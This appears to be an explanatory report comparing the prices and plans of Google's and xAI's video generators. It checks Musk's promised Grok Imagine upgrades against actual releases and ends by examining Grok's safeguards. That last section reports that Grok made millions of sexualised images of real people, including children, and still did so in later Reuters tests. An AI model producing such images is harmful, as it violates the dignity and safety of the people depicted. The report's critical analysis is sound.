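Companies usually release an AI model first as a preview, which they may change or withdraw at short notice. They later make it "generally available", which suggests that customers can rely on it. Omni 1.2 is generally available through both the Gemini API and Google's platform for businesses, according to *谷歌 Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash 发布* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese news site DoNews. Business customers can also reserve capacity. Van Weelie called version 1.1 generally available in the Gemini API, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* still labelled it a preview.

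Generally available models have not lasted long so far. From 3 December, Google routes requests for 1.1 to 1.2 automatically, according to TrustList. That was 14 weeks after it released 1.1 and four weeks after it released 1.2, so developers who had tuned prompts for 1.1 had four weeks to try them on 1.2. OpenAI promises a minimum of six months. The switch lowered developers' bills, and 1.2 may well be better, but a product that needs the same look month after month could suffer.

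Veo 3 is a poor alternative. In August, Google called it stable, unlike Veo 3.1, but its standard version costs 40 cents a second and even its Fast version costs more than Omni 1.2. Google is also more likely to retire it because it is older. It is more practical to use Omni 1.2 and keep a set of test prompts to run whenever Google changes the version.

### How to draft at low resolution and upscale

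Drafting at low resolution is the easiest way to save money on Omni. A 360p frame has a quarter of the pixels of a 720p frame, and costs a third as much. The procedure has three steps:

1. Generate several versions at 360p and pick the best.
2. Edit that version by chat until it is right.
3. Upscale only the finished clip to 720p, 1080p or 4K.

The chosen draft is enlarged to become the final clip, unlike a draft made on Veo 3.1 Lite. The final clip keeps the chosen draft's movement, framing and timing.

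Google publishes the upscaling rates in tokens and doesn't charge for the clip sent in. At the price of 1.2, they come to:

| Upscaling step | Tokens per second | Price per second | Eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360p to 720p | 2,896 | $0.035 | $0.28 |
| 720p to 1080p | 2,896 | $0.035 | $0.28 |
| 360p to 1080p | 5,792 | $0.070 | $0.56 |
| 720p or 1080p to 4K | 11,584 | $0.139 | $1.11 |

Suppose a developer makes ten eight-second versions and keeps one:

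| How the developer works | Final clip at 1080p | Final clip at 4K |
|---|---|---|
| Ten drafts at 360p, one upscaled | $2.41 | $3.24 |
| Ten drafts at 720p, one upscaled | $5.84 | $6.67 |
| All ten at the final resolution | $8.34 | $16.68 |

An edit to a 360p draft of this length adds at most 25 cents. The list has no direct upscale from 360p to 4K, so the $3.24 is for a developer who upscales to 720p first.

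Even for a single clip, generating at 360p and upscaling to 720p costs 5.8 cents a second, 17% less than generating at 720p. Lite is still the cheapest choice for a short clip, at 5 cents a second.

A fault in a 360p draft may stay hidden until the clip is upscaled. Small lettering on a package may be only a few pixels high at 360p, and a distant face not much larger, so the upscaler has little detail to work from. Drafts at 720p are safer for such shots and still cost 30% less than making all ten clips at 1080p. A developer could also upscale one early draft to check whether the important details come out clearly.

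### Watermarks and the likeness of real people

Every Omni video carries SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, embedded in the content itself. Google says anyone can check a video for it through the Gemini app, Gemini in Chrome or Google Search. On its business platform, Google also adds C2PA content credentials by default. C2PA is an industry standard for attaching signed information about how a file was made or edited. Other companies' tools can read this information, but it is lost if a website strips such data from uploads.

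SynthID isn't optional, according to WaveSpeedAI, though "by default" might suggest that developers can turn the marks off. Google's statements about the consumer apps are consistent with WaveSpeedAI's account. An advertiser should therefore assume that others can identify an Omni clip as AI-made.

However, a video may still be AI-generated if the check finds no watermark. SynthID identifies content from Google's AI, so a video made with another company's model may not have one. In the Gemini app, the answer also draws on the model's reasoning about the file, which is a guess and much weaker evidence than a detected watermark.

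Google's clearest limits on likeness concern avatars. Subscribers aged 18 or over can create an avatar that looks and sounds like them and put it in videos. According to Google's *Gemini Omni* page, the owner decides who else may use the avatar and when. Google also writes there that "only you can use your avatar", which presumably applies until the owner shares it.

Users can also put people in a video without these controls, by uploading up to five photos for Omni to work from. The page doesn't mention any step for getting those people's consent. A business that animates pictures of staff, customers or models should get their permission itself.

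Google was more cautious about voices at first. It held back speech editing when it launched Omni in May, according to WaveSpeedAI, which guessed that Google feared deepfakes (realistic fake videos of real people) in an election year. By November, developers could guide a new 1.2 clip with sound as well as pictures, 杨 reported, so a business needs permission for a recognisable voice as much as for a face.

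## How to work out what Grok Imagine costs and compare it with Google

Google is usually cheaper than xAI for a developer who pays by the second. For 720p video with sound, xAI charges 7 cents a second for the first Grok Imagine model and 14 cents for version 1.5, while Google's Veo 3.1 Lite costs 5 cents. Subscriptions are harder to compare because xAI doesn't publish how many clips its plans include. SuperGrok Lite, the $10 plan from March 2026, is no longer on xAI's price list.

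### How free use ended

xAI ended free use in two steps. On 9 January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of real people, it limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. This applied only on X, where the tools had been free with daily limits, according to Thomson, in *Musk's Grok limits image generation to paid users on X*. People could still make images in the separate Grok app without paying, ARY News' *Grok image generation only available for THESE users* noted.

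xAI took the second step around 23 March, when it closed Grok Imagine to free users altogether. Anyone who asked for an image or a video without a subscription saw an offer for SuperGrok, according to LatestLY's *xAI Restricts Grok Imagine Image and Video Generation to SuperGrok Subscribers* (2026). An xAI employee said on X that the tool would be paid-only "in the near term" and gave no date for free access to return. This was a day before OpenAI announced the end of Sora, so xAI wasn't reacting to that announcement.

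The reported reason was user growth, which is believable. xAI said on 2 February that Grok Imagine had made 1.245 billion videos in 30 days, in a post reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *xAI officially introduces Grok Imagine 1.0*. If computing cost just one cent per video, the total was more than $12 million a month, none of it paid by free users.

Judging by xAI's own pages, the near term has lasted at least eight months. xAI's *FAQ*, last updated in July, mentions free limits only for chat and voice, and in late November its price page listed only chat and agent requests on the free plan.

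### What SuperGrok Lite included

Musk introduced SuperGrok Lite around 25 March by posting a screenshot. The plan cost $10 a month, compared with $30 for SuperGrok, and let subscribers make videos of up to six seconds at 480p, according to Business Today (2026). Subscribers also got one AI agent and chat sessions twice as long as those of free users.

These limits were tight. Grok Imagine 1.0 had been able to make ten-second clips at 720p since February, and SuperGrok subscribers could presumably make clips like that. A 480p frame has less than half the pixels of a 720p frame. The screenshot didn't show the number of clips either. Cubbins, a reporter at PiunikaWeb, described the allowance as a handful of creations a day, while Business Today found only the words "limited usage". Nobody could work out the price per clip before subscribing.

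Lite saved $20 a month for anyone who had planned to buy SuperGrok, but it was a new charge for free users. Cubbins pointed out that the same features had been free a week earlier.

Reports differed on what subscribers to X Premium, the social network's own subscription, would get. LatestLY described Grok Imagine as exclusive to SuperGrok. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that X Basic and Premium subscribers could use it at no extra charge, with longer videos for Premium. Cubbins reported that some Premium subscribers couldn't get it to work reliably.

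New customers can no longer buy SuperGrok Lite. On 12 October xAI, now called SpaceXSI, replaced its separate plans with one called The X Subscription, according to its post *Introducing The X Subscription* (2026). Existing SuperGrok subscribers may keep their plan, price and features. This presumably includes Lite subscribers, though the post doesn't mention Lite.

### What xAI charges developers

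xAI opened its video API on 28 January 2026 with the first model and made version 1.5 generally available on 16 June. The table gives the June prices for the first model, from xAI's *grok-imagine-video*, and the late November prices for version 1.5, from xAI's *grok-imagine-video-1.5*.

| | First model | Version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 480p, per second | $0.05 | $0.08 |
| 720p, per second | $0.07 | $0.14 |
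| 1080p, per second | Not listed | $0.25 |
| Each image sent in | $0.002 | $0.01 |
| Video sent in, per second | $0.01 | Not listed |

The first model's price of 7 cents a second equals the $4.20 a minute that the press quoted for Grok Imagine 1.0. Both of xAI's pages show the 480p price most prominently, so developers can easily budget too little. A developer who budgets 8 cents a second for version 1.5 but orders 720p video will get a bill 75% higher than expected.

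Version 1.5 costs twice as much as the first model at 720p. It can only animate a starting image, whereas the first model can also work from text alone, according to the August documentation of TanStack, which makes software tools for developers. Every clip on version 1.5 therefore carries the image charge, and an eight-second clip at 720p costs $1.13, compared with 56 cents for one made from text on the first model. A developer who has only a written idea must first make a still image, for which Google Cloud charged 2 cents in August with Imagen 4 Fast.

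In return, xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) promises clearer speech, more believable movement and fewer distortions. A developer should check that the first model is still on sale before building on it, since the prices given for it here date from June.

### Grok Imagine and Google at 720p

The fairest comparison is 720p video with sound, which both companies sell:

| 720p with sound | Per second | Per minute | Eight-second clip |
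|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 Lite | $0.05 | $3.00 | $0.40 |
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | $0.07 | $4.17 | $0.56 |
| Grok Imagine, first model | $0.07 | $4.20 | $0.56 |
| Veo 3.1 Fast | $0.10 | $6.00 | $0.80 |
| Grok Imagine 1.5 | $0.14 | $8.40 | $1.13 |
| Veo 3.1 Standard | $0.40 | $24.00 | $3.20 |

Grok's first model costs 40% more than Veo 3.1 Lite and about the same as Omni. Version 1.5 costs more than everything except Standard. By the break-even rule, Lite is cheaper per usable clip than Grok's first model if the share of Lite clips you keep is more than 71% of the share of Grok clips you keep. Against version 1.5, Lite's share only has to be a little over a third of Grok's.

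xAI was in a better position in January. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) advertised the model as state of the art in quality, cost and speed, and compared it with Veo 3.1 Fast, Veo 3 and two versions of Sora 2. Fast then cost 15 cents a second, so Grok was less than half the price. Google undercut it two months later with Lite, and in November cut Omni's price to Grok's level. xAI's newer model went the other way.

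Google Cloud charges 40 cents a second, or $24 a minute, for Veo 3.1 Standard with sound. The DeepLearning.AI article gives the price with audio as $12 a minute, which is Google's price without sound (20 cents a second). Grok therefore cost less than a fifth as much as Standard, rather than the roughly one third implied by the article's figure. But Standard is the wrong model for a buyer who wants a low price, and the article didn't mention Lite or Fast.

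The article also puts Sora 2 Pro at $30 a minute and concludes that Grok was seven times cheaper. At the 30 cents a second OpenAI charged in November 2025, a minute cost $18, which would make Grok about four times cheaper. The $30 figure may be for a higher resolution than Grok offered.

Some evidence suggests that Grok's low price didn't mean poor clips. On LM Arena, where people choose between pairs of clips, Grok's first model scored 1,400 for animating images and Veo 3.1 scored 1,395. For video from text, Veo led by 1,371 to 1,362. With gaps this small, voters would prefer the leader only about 51% of the time. If voters were shown Veo 3.1 Standard, Grok was much better value. The scores don't show whether Lite's share of usable clips is at least 71% of Grok's, so a buyer would have to test that.

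Some jobs change the answer:

- **A shot of more than eight seconds.** Grok's API can make up to 15 seconds at once. A ten-second shot costs 70 cents on the first model. Lite needs two clips, which cost 50 cents together but have a join in the middle.
- **Editing an existing clip.** Lite can't do this. Eight seconds at 720p cost 64 cents on Grok's first model, including the charge for the clip sent in, and about 63 cents on Omni.
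- **Low resolution.** Grok's first model costs 5 cents a second at 480p, the same as Lite at 720p, so accepting a smaller picture saves nothing compared with Google. For rough drafts, Omni's 360p costs less than half as much.
- **1080p.** Lite costs 8 cents a second and Grok 1.5 costs 25, though Lite has to make the full eight seconds.

xAI also describes its price for extending a clip on the first model as a promotional rate, so it isn't a safe basis for a long-term budget.

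### Was a $10 plan cheaper than paying per clip?

As with Sora's $20 plan, the monthly fee can be judged by how many clips it would buy through an API. Ten dollars buys 200 seconds of Veo 3.1 Lite at 720p, or 25 eight-second clips. In *Veo 3.1 Lite pricing shows "$0.05 per video"*, a post on Google's developer forum, a developer reported paying 40 cents for one such clip, which matches this calculation.

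SuperGrok Lite's clips were shorter, so a closer comparison uses six-second clips. These cost 30 cents each on both Veo 3.1 Lite at 720p and Grok's first model at 480p, the plan's resolution. Ten dollars pays for 33 of them, so the plan was cheaper only for subscribers who made at least 34 a month, slightly more than one a day.

| Clips made in a month | Cost per clip on SuperGrok Lite | Six-second clip through either API |
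|---|---|---|
| 12 | $0.83 | $0.30 |
| 34 | $0.29 | $0.30 |
| 90 | $0.11 | $0.30 |

The plan was thus a good deal for someone who used it every day but a poor one for someone who made a few clips a month. Its exact value can't be calculated because xAI didn't publish the cap. The figure of ninety clips a month assumes three a day, which fits "a handful" but is a guess, and any images the subscriber made may have counted towards the same limit.

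A daily cap also suits uneven use poorly. A shop owner who needed 40 clips in one weekend and none for the rest of the month would probably have hit the limit on the first day, while the same clips would have cost $12 through an API. If the job needed 720p, the cheap 480p clips would not have been suitable.

However, many subscribers couldn't have used an API, and even Google AI Studio, which needs no programming, requires a paid developer account for Veo. The calculation also leaves out the longer chats and the agent that subscribers got.

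Images and videos from the Grok apps carry a visible watermark, which could spoil an advert. Users can't switch it off, and xAI forbids removing it. The help page describes the watermark only for the apps, so advertisers who prefer the API should check a sample clip first.

### What xAI's current plans are worth

In June, xAI began replacing separate daily limits for paid users with one weekly allowance, which subscribers can spend on video, images, chat, voice or coding. The X Subscription works in the same way. xAI's *Pricing* states the size of each allowance only as a multiple of the cheapest plan's:

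| Plan | Price a month | Allowance compared with Plus | Allowance per dollar compared with Plus | Six-second 720p clips the fee would buy on Veo 3.1 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | $8 | 1× | 1× | 26 |
| Premium | $30 | 4× | 1.07× | 100 |
| Super | $100 | 15× | 1.2× | 333 |
| Ultra | $200 | 50× | 2× | 666 |

Plus looks like the successor to SuperGrok Lite and costs $2 less. xAI includes Imagine in Plus but mentions making "images & videos" only in its description of Premium, so someone who wants Plus for video should check the feature list before paying.

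Premium costs $30, the same as SuperGrok did, so a person who only wants video saves nothing. SpaceXSI says Premium replaces three subscriptions that used to cost $90 together, including the coding tool Cursor and X Premium+.

A subscriber can measure what the allowance is worth. The Usage tab in Grok's settings shows the percentage of the week's allowance that each product has used:

1. Note the percentage for Imagine, make five six-second clips at 720p, and note it again.
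2. Divide the increase by five to get the share that one clip uses.
3. Multiply this share by the weekly fee, which is the monthly price × 12 ÷ 52. The result is the cost per clip for someone who uses the whole allowance.

Premium works out at $6.92 a week, and the 30-cent price of a Veo 3.1 Lite clip is 4.3% of that. For someone who uses the whole weekly allowance, Premium is cheaper if a clip uses less than 4.3% of it. For someone who leaves half unused, the threshold drops to about 2.2%. The resolution of later clips is also worth checking, because Grok switches from 720p to 480p once a subscriber reaches the plan's 720p limit.

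Super is the first plan xAI advertises with 15-second videos at 1080p. Through the API, such a clip costs $3.76 on version 1.5, so $100 buys 26. A subscriber who makes more than 26 such clips a month pays less on Super, if the plan's allowance covers that many. The comparison is approximate because xAI added a faster variant, 1.5 Fast, to its apps in June.

People who use up their allowance can buy extra credits, from $5. xAI says these cost more per clip than the allowance does, so the next plan up is worth comparing for anyone who needs them most weeks. Paid plans include access to the API, but xAI charges the full rate for every clip made there.

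## How to check Musk's promised Grok Imagine upgrade against what was released

Musk promised a "big release" of Grok Imagine for the week of 30 March 2026, but the model xAI released that week was for still images. The better video model, version 1.5, came out as a preview on 3 June and more widely on 16 June. In November xAI laid off most of the Grok Imagine team. Musk also claimed that the tool wasn't losing money, which is plausible, but xAI has published no figures to confirm it.

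### What Musk said and how it turned out

On 25 March, the day after OpenAI's announcement, Musk wrote on X that "The next Grok Imagine release will be epic" and "We are doubling down", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). *Elon Musk Teases 'Big' Update For Grok Imagine* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes another of his posts, "Big release next week." That article was published no later than 27 March, so "next week" ran from Monday 30 March to Sunday 5 April.

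On 30 March Musk replied to a post about Sora's losses, writing that Grok Imagine had a "positive gross margin" and was "not a money loser". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reacts To OpenAI Shutting Down Sora* reproduces the reply. It also reproduces an X user's forecast of a major upgrade "in the first half of April", which is easy to mistake for a promise by Musk.

Musk made his most specific promises on 3 April, in posts collected in Basenor's *xAI Imagine 2.0* (2026). He said that a Pro mode with 1080p images and video would arrive that month. He also said that "Imagine 2.0" needed a few more weeks of training and would bring major improvements in speech, sound, and the consistency of faces and details.

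| Date in 2026 | What Musk said | What xAI did | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | The next release will be "epic" | Released an image model on 3 April | Uncheckable |
| 25 March | "We are doubling down" | Released upgrades into September, then laid off most of the team in November | Missed |
| By 27 March | "Big release next week" | Released an image model on 3 April | Kept for images, missed for video |
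| 30 March | Grok Imagine has a positive gross margin | Published no figures | Uncheckable |
| 3 April | 1080p video this month | Added native 1080p on 31 July | Three months late |
| 3 April | Imagine 2.0 in a few weeks | Released Video 1.5 in June and an image model called 2.0 in August | Late, and only partly under that name |

The verdict on "doubling down" is the most debatable. Musk named no sum and no date, and xAI did keep improving the product for about five months. SpaceX also more than doubled its quarterly capital spending on AI, from $7.72 billion at the start of 2026 to $16.44 billion in the third quarter. But it spent that money on data centres and chips, many of which it rents to other companies, so the increase isn't evidence that it spent more on video. The layoffs are good evidence that spending on video fell.

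### Where Grok Imagine stood before the promise

xAI released Grok Imagine 1.0 on 2 February. It raised the limit to ten seconds and 720p and improved the sound. TechSpot found in xAI's own demonstrations that matching lips to speech was still a problem. It also quoted Oliver Campbell of the games company Capcom, who had put a cartoon character into a realistic scene and found that the result "gets very messy at 10 seconds". Speech and consistency were the two things that Musk later promised to improve.

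xAI says people made 1.245 billion videos in the 30 days before version 1.0 launched, when many could still make them for free. The figure therefore doesn't measure how popular that version was or how many people would pay for it.

Kanchwala's March feature list mentions both 720p and 1080p, but xAI promised only 720p for video in its launch post. Anyone who took 1080p video as the starting point would miss one of the main improvements that followed.

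### What xAI released in April

xAI launched Quality mode on Friday 3 April, within the promised week. xAI (2026) described it as "powered by our most advanced image generation model" and promised finer detail, better lettering and more control. People could choose it on the web and in the mobile apps, and the previous model stayed available as Speed mode. Quality mode reached business developers on 6 May, when xAI's *Grok Imagine Quality Mode API* (2026) described it as a tool for making and editing images.

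There was some reason to expect a video upgrade, because Musk made the promise just as OpenAI was leaving the video business and posted it with a series of AI-made clips. But Kanchwala had written that the update would improve image quality and make the model follow instructions more closely, which is a fair description of Quality mode. A better still image can also lead to a better video if the user animates it.

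So Musk kept the promise in a narrow sense. But a Sora customer who put off choosing a replacement for a week in order to get a better video model would not have gotten one.

The next addition, an agent mode that Musk announced on 1 May, did concern video. The software plans a short film, makes the images and six-second clips, and joins them. This helped people make longer videos, though from the same short clips. Codersera's *Grok Imagine Agent Mode* (2026) reports that the mode had four preset workflows, including one for short films and one for product stories, and that only subscribers on SuperGrok or a more expensive plan could use it.

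### What version 1.5 added

| Date in 2026 | Release | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | Video 1.5 preview | Animates a still image at up to 720p, through the API only |
| 16 June | Video 1.5 | General release on the API, with a faster variant in the apps |
| 31 July | Video 1.5 with references | Video from text, native 1080p, reference images and voices |
| 7 August | Image 2.0 | A new model for still images |
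| 5 September | Updated video agent | Better continuity between shots |

The preview took a starting image and a written description of the movement. According to xAI's *Grok Imagine 1.5 Preview* (2026), the model would keep the detail and lighting of that image, and developers could chain several shots into a longer scene.

On 16 June xAI took the model out of preview and put a variant called Video 1.5 Fast in its apps. xAI said that Fast "almost doubles generation speed", making a six-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, down from more than 40. Going from 40 seconds to 25 is 1.6 times as fast, and "almost doubles" would be accurate only if the old model took close to 50 seconds. Still, someone making clips one after another could finish 144 in an hour instead of at most 90. The figure is for the apps, so developers who use the standard model through the API would need to time it themselves.

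xAI also added a sidebar for organising projects, a search of past work and a way to run several prompts at once. The last of these may save more time than the faster model does, because a user no longer has to wait for one clip before starting the next.

The July update filled the largest gaps. Users could now supply up to seven reference images to set the look of a face, product or place, and a voice sample to keep a character's voice the same across scenes, according to xAI's *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026). Developers had to ask xAI for access to voice references. The 1080p output was "native", meaning the model makes the video at that size instead of enlarging a smaller one. Google appears to enlarge 720p video for Omni's 1080p setting, so buyers who need fine detail have a reason to compare the two, despite xAI's higher price.

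Version 1.5 also gained text-to-video on the API that day. TanStack's August documentation was therefore out of date in describing the model as needing a starting image. xAI first makes a still from the text and then animates it, so developers should check their first bill to see whether they are also charged for the still.

Version 1.5 may have been "Imagine 2.0" under another name, as the improvements match fairly well. Musk had promised better speech and more consistent faces, and xAI advertised clearer speech and fewer distortions in June, then the reference images and voices in July. If these are the same project, "a few weeks" became two months for the preview and ten and a half weeks for the general release. xAI's *Image 2.0* (2026) used the 2.0 name for a still-image model instead. When xAI updated the video agent in September to use that model, it still called the video product 1.5.

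### How to read a blind-vote leaderboard

Musk's word "epic" can't be tested, but the quality of the clips can, at least roughly. On a blind-vote leaderboard, a website shows visitors two clips made from the same prompt without naming the models, and they pick the better one. From many such votes the site calculates a score for each model. The gap between two scores predicts how often voters will prefer the higher-scoring model. On the usual scale, with a gap of d points:

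share of votes for the higher-scoring model = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d ÷ 400))

Two models with equal scores each get 50% of the votes. A model with a 100-point lead gets 64%, and one with a 400-point lead gets 91%.

A score is therefore useful only when compared with another from the same board at the same time. We would need the score of ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 to tell whether Grok Imagine beat it with its reported 1,473 for animating images. If Seedance were 20 points behind, voters would still prefer its videos about 47% of the time.

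Whether Grok beat Veo 3.1 depends on the leaderboard and the task. Kanchwala reported in March that Grok Imagine had passed Veo 3.1 and Sora on one leaderboard, DesignArena. Version 1.0 ranked first at launch for both text-to-video and image-to-video on the leaderboards of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. But voters on LM Arena were almost evenly split between Grok and Veo, so "as good as Veo 3.1" would have been a safer claim than "better".

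High rankings also don't last long. The Next Web's *Grok’s image tools get a professional upgrade* reported that xAI's new image model came second to OpenAI's on Arena's image boards in August. On 10 August, three days after xAI launched that model, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) announced that Microsoft's new model had taken second place for images made from text. It scored 79 points higher than its predecessor, enough for voters to prefer it to the older model about 61% of the time.

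Google has done better in video since the spring. Omni Flash ranked first for generating video on Video Arena in mid-2026, ahead of any Grok model listed there. Google has since released two more versions of Omni, and xAI changed version 1.5 in July and September. Anyone choosing between them in December should check the current scores and also test both on their own prompts, because voters don't see what a clip cost or how long it took to make.

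### The November layoffs

In mid-November, The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reported that in one week xAI had laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine. People familiar with the situation said this was most of the team. TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, a Chinese news brief of 13 November, relayed the same number and said a few employees had stayed to keep the product running. Users could still make images and videos, but the brief called the tool's future uncertain.

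Another Chinese report put the number at about 70 rather than 60 and said that xAI began hiring again at once. The hiring could mean that xAI wanted a different video team, not just a smaller one. It could also mean that xAI was recruiting for other products, which fits better with TMTPost's account of a few people left to maintain Grok Imagine.

xAI's releases since then also suggest that video isn't a priority. Releasebot's *xAI Release Notes* (2026), a log of the company's product updates, lists 11 updates to the coding tool Grok Build between 17 November and 2 December, and none to Grok Imagine. This is weak evidence, since coding tools get many small fixes and a new video team would need months to produce a model.

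Grok Imagine was still on sale in late November, so developers can use it, but they should be ready to switch to another service. A small maintenance team can keep a model running but probably can't train a better one. xAI also withdraws models quickly. On 19 November it removed grok-build-0.1, a coding model released in May, from the API. It makes sense for developers to save the prompts and starting images for any Grok clips they might need to remake, and to test them on a second model now.

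### Why xAI cut the team

Saving on salaries is the least convincing explanation. Even if each of the 60 people cost $1 million a year, the company would save $60 million a year, which is less than Anthropic will soon pay SpaceX every day to rent its chips.

SpaceX disclosed the rental in May, in the prospectus for its stock market listing. Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, as the Substack newsletter theinnovationattorney noted. *Musk Admits SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI* (Faisal, 2026) cites a New York Times report that this will rise to about $3.1 billion a month in December, once SpaceX delivers all the capacity Anthropic has ordered. Google, xAI's rival in video, pays about $800 million a month.

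Musk has told employees that the money each chip earns matters more than benchmark scores, according to the same report. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a warning to engineers that "wasting GPUs" is a firing offence. Musk renamed the engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026).

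By that standard, Grok Imagine was in trouble. SpaceX's AI unit had 6.3 million paying subscribers at the time of the prospectus. If each had paid $30 a month, all of it for Grok Imagine, the total would have been $189 million a month, about 6% of what Anthropic will pay. This shows how little revenue Grok Imagine could have brought in, though it doesn't compare earnings per chip, because video uses only some of SpaceX's chips.

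Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* argues, however, that the original deal with Anthropic used idle capacity. If so, SpaceX didn't have to take chips from Grok Imagine in May, which weakens the rental explanation. Anthropic has since ordered enough extra capacity to more than double its monthly payments once SpaceX delivers it. But SpaceX has also been buying chips rapidly, and there is no direct evidence that it moved any from video to a customer.

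The other explanation is that xAI wanted to concentrate on coding and on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. This has better support because TMTPost, in its report on the layoffs, cited people familiar with the matter who said xAI was moving its resources to coding tools and Grok Bot, an agent product.

xAI's shift toward coding had been visible for months. In July xAI presented its Grok 4.5 model more as a tool for coding and agents than as a consumer chatbot, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In August SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Musk told Cursor's staff that xAI had "fallen behind", according to a report in The Information cited by Pearl (2026) in *Not ‘Used to Losing’*.

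The two explanations are compatible. A chip that is making videos can't also train a coding model or be rented out, and Musk seems to have decided that both were better uses. Keeping a few people to run the existing model fits this reading, since it lets xAI keep collecting subscriptions without using chips to train a successor. In March, when Musk was promising to do the opposite, OpenAI had given much the same reason for closing Sora.

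### Did Grok Imagine make money?

Gross margin is the revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service, which for AI video are mainly the computing used to make each clip. Gross margin doesn't account for researchers' pay or the cost of training the model, so a product can have a positive gross margin and still lose money overall, as IBTimes UK pointed out. Musk treated "positive gross margin" and "not a money loser" as the same thing, but the second is a much stronger claim.

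SpaceX's accounts can't settle either one. The prospectus gave no separate revenue for Grok subscriptions or the xAI API, according to theinnovationattorney, let alone for one feature. SpaceX reports a combined result for its whole AI unit, which includes xAI's products, the social network X, chip rentals and, since August, Cursor.

That unit lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when Musk made the claim, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. It lost $1.26 billion in the second quarter, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*. These losses don't show that Musk was wrong, because they include the cost of research and of running everything else in the unit.

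The better results since then don't support Musk either. The unit's third-quarter revenue rose to $7.56 billion from $813 million a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Gerut's *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (2026) reported that SpaceX made its first operating profit since going public and that AI brought in more than Starlink, its satellite internet service. But at May's contract rate, Anthropic alone would account for $3.75 billion of that quarter's AI revenue, about half. Udinmwen's claim that chip rental makes up more than half of SpaceX's total revenue is harder to confirm, since the AI unit's revenue also includes sales from Grok, X and Cursor.

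xAI may well have made a gross profit on clips sold through its API. In March, developers paid 42 cents for six seconds of 720p video from the first model. At $2 for an hour of GPU time, roughly the rate behind Forbes' estimate for Sora, 42 cents buys 12.6 minutes on one GPU. xAI said the model took a little over 40 seconds to make such a clip in the apps. If the API was about as fast, xAI could have used up to about 18 GPUs at once for each clip without selling it at a loss, compared with the four assumed by the analyst behind the Sora estimate.

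Subscriptions are harder to judge, because the fee also pays for chat and other features. Suppose a subscriber pays $30 a month and makes videos that cost xAI $10. If xAI credits half the fee to Grok Imagine, the tool earns a $5 profit, but if it credits a quarter, the tool loses $2.50. xAI has never explained how it divides the fee.

Musk made the claim about a week after xAI had stopped letting people use Grok Imagine for free. Free clips cost money to make and bring in no fee, so ending them would have improved the margin immediately. The claim could therefore have been true on 30 March even if it was false in January, when Grok Imagine was making more than a billion videos a month.

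Even if Musk was right, a positive gross margin wasn't enough to protect the team. A clip that costs 10 cents to make and sells for 42 cents earns money, but the chips that made it might have earned more from Anthropic.

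## How to judge Grok's safeguards against sexual images of real people

In January 2026 xAI sharply reduced the number of sexual images of real people that Grok posts on X. But Grok's private chatbot still made them in most of the tests that Reuters ran afterwards. To judge a claim that xAI has fixed the problem, readers should check which of X, the Grok app and the website it covers, and whether it covers paying users.

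### Two features that reports often merge

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok Imagine a "spicy" setting, which could generate sexual images and video without a photo of anyone. In late December 2025 X added an "edit image" button, which let users alter pictures that other people had posted. People used it for nudification, turning photos of clothed people into nude or sexualised images. Fatimah (2026) reported in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* that many complaints followed the button's release.

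The January scandal was therefore mainly about editing existing photos. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a DeepLearning.AI article, obscures this with a headline about X rolling back "spicy" image generation, although the main change it describes is a ban on altering photos to show real people in revealing clothing.

Later complaints concern other parts of Grok. Reuters tested photo editing in the private chatbot. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that looks for child abuse material online, found that people had used the standalone Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to the newsletter Indicator. A June 2026 report on famous women concerned material Grok was still hosting. Virginia and Oregon, which sued in November, object to both the spicy setting and the editing on X.

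### How many images Grok made

The best-known estimate is about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. It comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The centre is a British nonprofit that studies harmful content online, and its researchers worked from a random sample:

| | |
|---|---|
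| Period | 29 December 2025 to 8 January 2026 |
| Images Grok made and posted on X | About 4.6 million |
| Images in the sample | 20,000 |
| Sexualised images in the sample | 12,995 (65%), or about 3 million on X |
| Sexualised images of children in the sample | 101 (0.5%), or about 23,000 on X |

They counted a photorealistic image as sexualised if it showed sexual fluids, a person in a sexual position or situation, or a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, so a picture of an adult in a bikini counted.

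The published table gives single figures, but we can work out the sampling error. For the images of children, the 95% range is roughly

101 ± 1.96 × √101 ≈ 101 ± 20

or 81 to 121 images in the sample. Each sampled image represents about 231 on X, so the range for the whole period is about 19,000 to 28,000. For all sexualised images, sampling error is only about 1%.

Misclassified images matter more for the larger figure. The researchers sorted the images with an AI tool that had an F1 score of 95%, which combines the share of flagged images that were sexualised with the share of sexualised images that the tool caught. If all the mistakes ran in one direction, the true total could be as low as 2.7 million or as high as 3.3 million. The figure for children is more likely to be too low, because reviewers counted only people who were clearly under 18.

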